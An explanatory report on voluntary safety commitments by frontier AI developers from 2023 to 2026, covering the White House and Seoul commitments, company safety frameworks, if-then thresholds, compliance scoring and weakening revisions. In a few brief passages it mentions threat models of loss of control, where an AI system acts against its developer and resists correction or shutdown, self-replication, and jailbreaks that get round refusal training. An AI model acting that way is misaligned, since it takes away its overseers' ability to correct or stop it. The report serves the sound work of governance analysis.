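# Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

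## What the companies have promised and how to judge the wording

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made such commitments to two American administrations, at an international summit in Seoul, and in policy documents that they write, publish and revise themselves. These documents, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are generally called safety frameworks. They describe how a company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models.

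### The companies and the risks

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. The Seoul text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that qualified in 2024 may no longer qualify.

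The frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed three threats as the most common. The first is biological weapons, often together with chemical ones. A model might help a person with little training do work that now takes an expert. The second is cyberattack, for instance on critical infrastructure. The third is automated AI research, where models do the work of a company's researchers and AI progress speeds up, perhaps faster than anyone can prepare safeguards. Some companies add loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. The threats covered vary a good deal between frameworks. Meta's first framework, for example, covered only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons.

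When companies first made these promises, the dangers lay in the future, but that has changed for at least one danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework.

Companies have several reasons to make safety commitments that no law requires. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the frameworks in 2023 and then urged companies to adopt it, set out the case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A promise about future models gives a company a schedule. If it expects a dangerous ability in two years, it knows what its security team must have ready by then. Such a promise also lets people agree on what to do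 when the danger comes, even if they disagree about how soon that will be. Voluntary rules also let companies and governments try out regulation before anyone enacts it.

Companies also have self-interested reasons to make commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. A company that publishes early may also shape the law that later binds its rivals. GovAI, a governance research centre, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

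Those laws make it harder to say which commitments are voluntary, because a statute may require a company to publish a framework but let it decide most of the content. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy voluntary in February of that year. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May, it described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond those duties.

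### The main commitments, July 2023 to September 2026

The framework dates below come from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks. The sources for the White House commitments under President Biden are EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the Longterm Wiki and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Seoul date comes from the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the source for the September 2026 accord is Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

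- July 2023: seven companies make commitments to the White House.
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join them.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in a beta version.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.
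- 26 July 2024: Apple joins the White House commitments.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic issues version 2.0 of its policy.
- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA publish frameworks, xAI publishes a draft, and Google DeepMind issues version 2.0.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issues version 2 of its framework.
- 20 August 2025: xAI publishes its finished framework.
- 22 September 2025: Google DeepMind issues version 3.0.
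- 24 February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0, which drops its pause commitment.
- 7 April 2026: Meta issues version 2 of its framework.
- 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind issues version 3.1.
- 30 June 2026: xAI issues a revised framework.
- 8 July 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.4.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### How an if-then commitment works

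The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks. In these, a developer promises that if a model reaches a specified level of ability, it will have specified safeguards in place, or stop. Karnofsky worked through an example for chemical and biological weapons that shows where the difficulties lie.

It starts with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the threshold when its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

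Next the company needs a test of whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined novices money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Researchers can substitute laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but those are slow and expensive. The usual test in 2024 was a set of questions about biology and chemistry, which are much easier than the real task. The company can therefore argue that a model that does badly on them is far from the threshold, but it learns little from a good score. Results can also mislead because a model may have memorised the answers, or may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools than it did in the test. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, in which the duty starts when tests suggest that the threshold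 is near, before the model has clearly crossed it.

The next part is the required safeguards, and the example has two. The company must reliably prevent users from getting the dangerous advice out of the model, which is hard because people keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round a model's training to refuse. The company must also protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can undo its refusal training.

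The last step is the consequence if the safeguards are missing. In Karnofsky's version, the company may not release the model or even store it until it can meet both requirements, which in practice means pausing development once warning signs appear. This pause commitment could be the most burdensome part for a company. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, but these conditions vary widely. At G42, an Abu Dhabi company, capabilities development "must be paused" if the necessary security is out of reach. For OpenAI, METR quotes a passage that lets the company's leadership make the final decision and accept whatever risk remains.

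### Ratchet or drift

One hypothesis is that these promises have ratcheted up, with companies adding to them in each round and taking little back. A competing hypothesis is that they have drifted, with companies replacing fixed duties with weaker wording, or with wording that leaves more to their own judgement.

Competition could plausibly strengthen or weaken safety commitments. Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that can release powerful models only with strong safeguards compete to build those safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues the opposite, that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, and that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. Reasoning about incentives won't settle which view is right, so one has to compare the texts of the commitments.

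Under a ratchet, each new version of a policy would keep existing duties at the same strength or greater, add new risks to those already covered, and give outside reviewers more access. Under drift, new versions would remove numbers from thresholds, change "will" to "may", add more exceptions, and move decisions from outside bodies to the company's own officers.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 306 existing commitments had changed materially. In 230 of those cases, or 75 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. However, the same revisions added 173 new commitments, and the count gives a duty to hold a meeting the same weight as a duty to stop training. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the coding, with no second human coder. The count is a good reason to read the clauses closely,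 though not a substitute for doing so.

Some weakening may also be sensible, because a company can drop a commitment that experience showed did no good. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily tell this from backsliding unless the company lists its changes and gives reasons.

### Six questions to ask of any version

Zhu treated a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or the consequence. The questions below cover mostly the same features and add the rules for revision.

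1. Which models and risks does the promise cover? A promise about release may leave out a model that the company uses only internally. Small edits matter here. Meta at one point deleted the words "match or" from its framework's scope, and models that merely equalled the frontier fell outside it.
2. What triggers a duty? Outsiders can check a number, a named test or a date. They have a harder time with "substantially". Google DeepMind's threshold for faster AI research once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and later referred only to "historical rates".
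3. What must the company then do? It might have to stop training, withhold a model, add a filter or write a report, and these differ enormously in cost.
4. How firm is the verb, and what exceptions apply? Zhu puts "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice at the top of a ladder, then "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", with "recommend" and "encourage" at the bottom. The exceptions include competitor clauses, which make a company's duty depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's version 2 has one, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company can get a similar effect by counting only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other available models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards sink across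 the whole industry.
5. Who decides, and who checks? The decision may rest with the chief executive or the board. The check may come from colleagues, or from an outside body with access to non-public material, which is what external review means.
6. How can the company change the text? The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes of approach in public updates. Practice varies: Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for most of its recent revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest, and Zhu found no account of any kind for xAI's.

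### The same promise written twice

An invented company might write a firm promise about biological weapons:

> Before we release any model or use it inside the company, we will run the published pathogen test on it. If the model scores above 20 percent, we will not release or use it until an outside laboratory confirms in writing that our safeguards block the kind of help the test measures. This applies whatever other companies do. The board may amend this promise only after 90 days' public notice, with every change marked and explained.

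Or it might write a discretionary one:

> We evaluate our most advanced models for biological risk as appropriate. If we determine that a model significantly increases that risk, we aim to apply proportionate safeguards, taking into account comparable models already on the market. Our chief executive makes the final decision and may seek outside advice. We may update this approach as our understanding develops.

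| Question | Firm version | Discretionary version |
|---|---|---|
| Models and risks | Every model, internal use included; help with pathogens | "Most advanced" models only; any biological risk |
| Trigger | A score above 20 percent on a published test | The company's finding of a "significant" increase |
| Required action | No release or use until safeguards pass | "Proportionate" safeguards |
| Verb and exceptions | "Will"; no exceptions | "Aim to"; depends on rival models |
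| Who decides and checks | An outside laboratory must confirm | The chief executive decides; outside advice is optional |
| Changing the text | 90 days' notice, changes marked and explained | At any time, with no notice |

Suppose the model scores 30 percent and the company releases it the following week with no letter from a laboratory. Under the firm text, anyone who learns those facts knows that the company broke its promise. Under the discretionary text, the company could reply that it did not find the increase significant, that it thought its safeguards proportionate, or that a rival's model was just as capable, and an outsider would have no standard for disputing any of these replies. Looking only at the verbs would miss some of this difference, because "we evaluate" is on the top rung of Zhu's ladder even when "as appropriate" removes most of its force.

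The firm version still has a weakness, because it covers only what one test measures. A model that scored 15 percent but was dangerous by some other biological route would pass. Under the looser text, a conscientious company could act on that danger, though a careless one could ignore it.

Real revisions mix gains and losses in the same way. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in Meta's 2026 framework, but Meta also changed its stated response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Whether the framework became stronger overall depends on how much weight that change is given relative to the new commitments. A single sentence can also combine firm and weak wording. Microsoft promised that it "will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk that it cannot "sufficiently mitigate", which is a firm promise to pause but lets Microsoft decide what mitigation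 is sufficient.

Conduct needs to be assessed separately from wording, because a company can do far more than a weak promise requires, or break a strong one. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is evidence that the company ran its evaluations and published an awkward result, but not of whether the framework's wording had improved. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment was a change of wording, and does not by itself show that the company went on to train or release anything it would otherwise have held back. Wording does affect how much of the conduct outsiders can judge, because a breach of a firm promise is easy to identify and a breach of a vague one is very hard to show. The developer with the firmest text may well end up with the longest list of documented breaches as a result.

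## The White House commitments of July 2023

The first commitments grew out of a meeting in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on the safety of their products. The administration consulted twenty other governments while drafting the text, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July, the leaders of seven companies joined Biden in the Roosevelt Room to announce the commitments. EPIC lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but said that managing the risks of AI would require new laws.

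Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, while the company was preparing to release its Apple Intelligence features. Elon Musk's xAI never publicly joined, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether anyone had asked xAI to.

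### Which models, and for how long

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments excluded every model then on the market.

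If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every flagship model released since then. If it means the day a new model comes out, a company slightly behind its rivals could release one model after another without having to test or report on any of them. The text does not specify which meaning applies or how to measure whether a model is "overall more powerful".

The companies that joined in September signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which makes more sense for a company like Cohere, whose next model might never reach the frontier. In other ways, the September version is looser. Companies have to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Testing and information sharing must also be consistent with "contractual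 obligations", which companies choose to take on.

Both versions have the same duration clause. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

### The eight commitments

1. Red-teaming. Companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack each major new model in search of dangerous behaviour. The listed dangers are biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattack, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. An outsider can check whether a company reports tests for each of these, though not how hard the testers tried. The introduction to the document puts testing before release, but the numbered commitment leaves the timing out.
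2. Information sharing. Companies promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Membership is easy to check. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about dangers, however, so a company that joins one and tells the other members nothing has arguably complied.
3. Security of model weights. Companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The yardstick is how the company protects its other valuable secrets, and outsiders can verify almost none of this.
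4. Outside reports of flaws. Companies promised rewards, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to add AI systems to an existing "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security holes. Anyone can look up whether a company has such a scheme. The text does not settle which flaws must qualify.
5. Marking AI-generated content. Companies promised watermarks or other records of origin for audio and visual content, and a tool to recognise their own output. Users can test this themselves. But the promise leaves out written text, has no deadline, and covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark.
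6. Public reports. For each significant new release, companies promised a report on safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial tests. This is probably the most checkable of the eight, since a report either exists or doesn't. A company may still withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if it thinks publication would be irresponsible.
7. Research on societal risks. Companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. There is no budget or headcount to check, and no share of computing power, unlike in a separate pledge that OpenAI made the same month.
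8. Society's greatest challenges. Companies agreed to support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support training and public understanding. Most of them wanted to do much of this anyway, so it is hard to see how a company would break the promise.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

The text of the commitments contains no test for whether a company has kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides one by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. Seven indicators cover public reporting, for example, and two cover bug bounties. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt describes. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that each company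 would control its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on a quarter of the answers is high for such narrow yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

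| Signed | Scores, in percent | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

The average score across all sixteen companies was 53.3 percent, according to the results section of the published paper. The paper's abstract gives 54 percent, the abstract on the journal's website gives 52, and the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives 53. Adobe's score may explain part of the discrepancy, because the paper lists it as 36.7 percent but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50.

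The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The researchers suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their business better, and this seems right. Palantir, for example, mostly builds software around other companies' models and has few weights of its own to protect, so a low score is weak evidence of neglect.

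Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Apple and Nvidia, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the scores it describes average 17 percent.) Outside reporting of flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34.4 percent, with eight companies at zero.

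The best result, 92.2 percent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because half of the companies, including Inflection, made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 percent, with Apple scoring zero.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for every danger on the list. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review from the first anniversary of the commitments, is consistent with this. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with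 government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

The two assessments disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman counted it as a failure in mid-2024 because it excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues, who used evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI both points. The bounty may have changed in between. But Stein-Perlman also thought the commitment's wording was so vague that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies", in which case both verdicts are defensible.

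### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with an excellent but secret programme against insider threats scores the same zero as a company with none. The companies had promised to publish only their reports on new models and their red-teaming and safety procedures, so a company could keep its other promises in private and still score badly. The 17 percent for weight security therefore measures disclosure and does not show how many companies' weights a competent attacker could steal.

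Wang and colleagues accept this but still count nondisclosure against the companies. They argue that the companies made these promises publicly and have often declared their support for transparency. One stated purpose of the commitments was to earn the public's trust, which is difficult if the public cannot see what the companies did. They concede that full disclosure of security practices could help attackers. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights by describing its practices in general terms, so others could presumably do the same without much danger.

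The scoring is strict about evidence but lenient about substance. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every indicator also counts equally toward the total, so a company scores as much for describing its model's capabilities, which all sixteen companies do and which is also good marketing, as for securing its model weights.

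The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise about the goal and about what evidence is enough, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months after signing. They wanted such reports partly to find out whether companies had changed anything because of the promise, which their own scores do not measure.

### What the companies reported

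In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories of two agreements to ask what they had done about each numbered commitment. The agreements were the White House commitments and an accord on AI and elections that 27 companies had signed in Munich in February 2024. The Brennan Center's review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), grades only the elections accord. Across three opportunities to report, the companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4 percent of that accord's eight promises, and the reviewers accepted their responses without checking them. The review is little direct evidence about the White House commitments, although they shared the elections accord's defect of not requiring companies to report anything.

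Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI answered questions about the White House commitments. Microsoft received questions about both agreements but wrote only about elections.

Inflection's reply is the most candid. Eighteen months after promising outside testing, the company was still "exploring ways" to involve independent experts in evaluating its models. It had no formal watermarking system. It "planned" regular public reports on its systems, though it had promised in July 2023 to publish them with each significant release. None of this is clearly a breach, because the commitments have no deadlines and Inflection may not have released a model within their scope.

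More than 70 outside experts helped OpenAI assess the risks of GPT-4o, and the American and British AI safety institutes had early access to a research version of o1. Stability AI set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it signed the commitments.

Other measures that companies cited predated the commitments. Palantir cited a bug bounty started in 2019, and OpenAI cited a grant programme announced in May 2023, two months before the signing. Under the promise to help citizens understand AI, OpenAI listed case studies of its business customers. Wang and colleagues gave no company the point for that promise. On model weights, OpenAI wrote that it had dedicated "significant resources" to protecting them, and Google described its general security framework. Neither reply gave enough detail for an outsider to judge how secure the weights were.

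### After January 2025

The commitments did not legally depend on the administration that obtained them. Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on them, and the Trump administration later rescinded that order. As Wang and colleagues point out, the rescission did not undo the commitments. However, the new administration had no interest in asking about them.

After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would stand by the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

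Early in 2025 Anthropic deleted several of the commitments from its website, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which cited the watchdog group The Midas Project. Taking down a web page does not withdraw a promise, but it does remove evidence. In a paper published later that year, Wang and colleagues held up Anthropic's page on its commitments as a model for other companies because it matched each commitment to the company's actions. Anthropic has since published a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, which is arranged by theme and was last updated on 23 July 2026.

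It is unclear whether the 2023 commitments are still in effect. They were to last until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" replaced them, but the text does not specify whose regulation would count or who would decide whether it met that condition. Companies made no comparable set of promises to the Trump White House until the accord of September 2026.

### The six questions applied

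The 2023 text covers more kinds of risk than most of the later safety frameworks, from biological weapons to bias. But it applies to a narrower set of models, because the commitments to test and report cover only public releases, not models that a company uses only internally.

Those duties apply when a company releases a sufficiently powerful model. The document sets no capability threshold, which matters most for what the company must then do. It must test and publish, but none of the eight commitments requires it to withhold a model. Suppose a company's testers found that a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. The company would have to publish a report, but it could omit that finding as too dangerous to publish and release the model the same day. The document's introduction refers to a duty to make products safe before release, but no numbered commitment makes safety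 a condition of release.

The commitments mostly use firm verbs, such as "commit" and "will", which would put them near the top of Zhu's ladder. But a company that commits to "advancing" research or "supporting" an initiative can comply with very little effort. The commitments have no competitor clause, although on one reading of the July scope, a company's duties can cease to apply if a rival has a stronger model.

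The company decides nearly everything else, including whether a model is in scope, which experts to invite, and what to publish. Outside experts take part in the red-teaming, but nobody is assigned to check compliance, and the companies do not have to report to the White House on what they did. The commitments include no procedure for amending or withdrawing from them, and a company that stopped honouring them would not have to tell anyone.

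## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before it opened, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Several did, although only Anthropic then had what is now called a safety framework. At the summit, four developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

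Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Publication, which had been a request at Bletchley, became a promise with a deadline. The companies also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

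### What the companies promised

In the text archived by AGORA, the signatories undertake to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The text has three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. Under Outcome 1, companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", and to that end they "will":

- "assess the risks" of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I);
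- "set out thresholds" at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check whether a model has breached them (II);
- "articulate" how they will identify and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds (III);
- "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks reach the thresholds (IV);
- "continually invest" in their ability to do all this (V).

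Under Outcome 2, on accountability, companies commit to follow the first five paragraphs and assign people and resources to the work. Under Outcome 3, on transparency, they commit to "provide public transparency" on implementation, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also commit to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to the framework.

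Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. A company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below its threshold. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed this as a promise to halt dangerous models, but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

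This is looser than Karnofsky's if-then example, in which the company names the required safeguards in advance. A Seoul signatory only has to explain how it will identify safeguards, and then judges for itself whether they have reduced the risk enough.

Another sentence, near the top of the text, may weaken the promise further. The signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this covers paragraph IV, including the promise not to develop a model. A company that dropped its pause commitment and published its reasons, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could argue that it was still honouring its Seoul commitments, so long as it managed risks "effectively" in some other way. The governments probably did not intend this reading, since they had advertised the promise to stop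 as a main achievement of the summit.

The signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices". The list repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 in their original order, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges, but some of the wording is weaker. In 2023 companies had committed to set up or join a forum for sharing information, whereas at Seoul they agreed "to work toward information sharing". The text omits the Bletchley promise of access before release. It says companies should "consider results" from outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, but does not commit them to letting any government test a model.

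### The signatories

The sixteen original signatories came from six countries:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu AI

The chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also joined shortly before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025. Their joining is the latest update listed on the UK government's page on the commitments.

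Ten of the twenty had also signed the White House commitments.

### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The exact dates in the table below come from Zhu's collection of frameworks. The entries for companies without a framework are based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published documents, and on METR's December 2025 comparison, which still listed only twelve companies with one. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides later evidence on Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It is a review of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

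| Signatory | Framework published | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Published before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Published before Seoul |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Published four days before Seoul |
| Naver, Magic | 2024 | Published |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | February 2025 | Published in the month of the deadline |
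| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Draft only; six months late |
| IBM | None on severe risks | Summary of existing AI governance |
| Samsung | None on severe risks in METR's count | Separate framework for AI on devices |
| Mistral | None by July 2026 | Missed |
| Zhipu | None by July 2026 | Missed |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax, 01.AI | None by December 2025 | Missed |

The deadline had some effect. Three companies had frameworks when the summit opened, and twelve had at least a draft by the end of February 2025. Six of those twelve released finished frameworks in the final month.

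xAI's draft included a promise of a final version within three months. The company missed that date too, 10 May 2025, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of The Midas Project. The finished document took another three months.

Sources conflict on whether Zhipu published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the company as having published one that it was still putting into practice. Eight months later the institute reported that Zhipu had no published framework, and METR's index never included one. The later finding is probably right.

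The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled all components of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, divides these results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. These totals fit the table if the six that fell short are the six original signatories without a framework. The four partial cases would then include Meta, which published its framework on time but which The Midas Project named among the failures. Even among the companies that met every component, the highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

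### A document and a threshold

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check. The signatories also promised to set thresholds, and agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Outsiders therefore have no stated level of dangerous capability to test for in these three companies' models. The companies may still have kept this promise, because a Seoul threshold can be based on something other than capability, such as an estimate of risk or the setting in which people use the model.

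Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and concentrates on risks to its business customers. This is consistent with what its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said on the day the company signed. He listed disinformation, bias and human oversight as concerns and spoke of prioritising the risks "most likely to create problems". A framework about those harms is hard to describe as "focused on severe risks", though prioritising them may well be right for a company selling software to businesses.

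Even the nine frameworks with thresholds are not equally usable. G42's biological threshold concerns help for "an individual with only introductory biology experience". An evaluator could recruit such people for a trial, although G42 does not specify how much help would count. Microsoft rates a model's danger as low, medium, high or critical. The critical level includes a model that "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because the science of risk assessment is young and it wants flexibility. That is a fair reason, but the choice leaves Microsoft to decide what is significant. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but narrower. Magic also allows itself to raise its thresholds, with its board's approval and advice from outside experts, if evidence emerges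 that more capable models are safe.

A usable threshold also needs a consequence. The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment, and METR's lists show which companies wrote conditions for stopping each:

- both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft
- deployment only: Naver, Amazon and xAI
- development only: Magic and Nvidia
- neither: Cohere

As of December 2025, six of the twenty signatories had published capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. That count is generous because METR recorded only whether such conditions existed and did not assess how firm they were.

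At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. The United States and Britain took part, but China did not. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, had said at the announcement of the company commitments that thresholds needed to be "interoperable". The companies instead published thresholds that differ in what they measure and how, so a model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

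### China's parallel commitments

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a separate set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent among the first signatories, along with Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that also signed the Seoul text.

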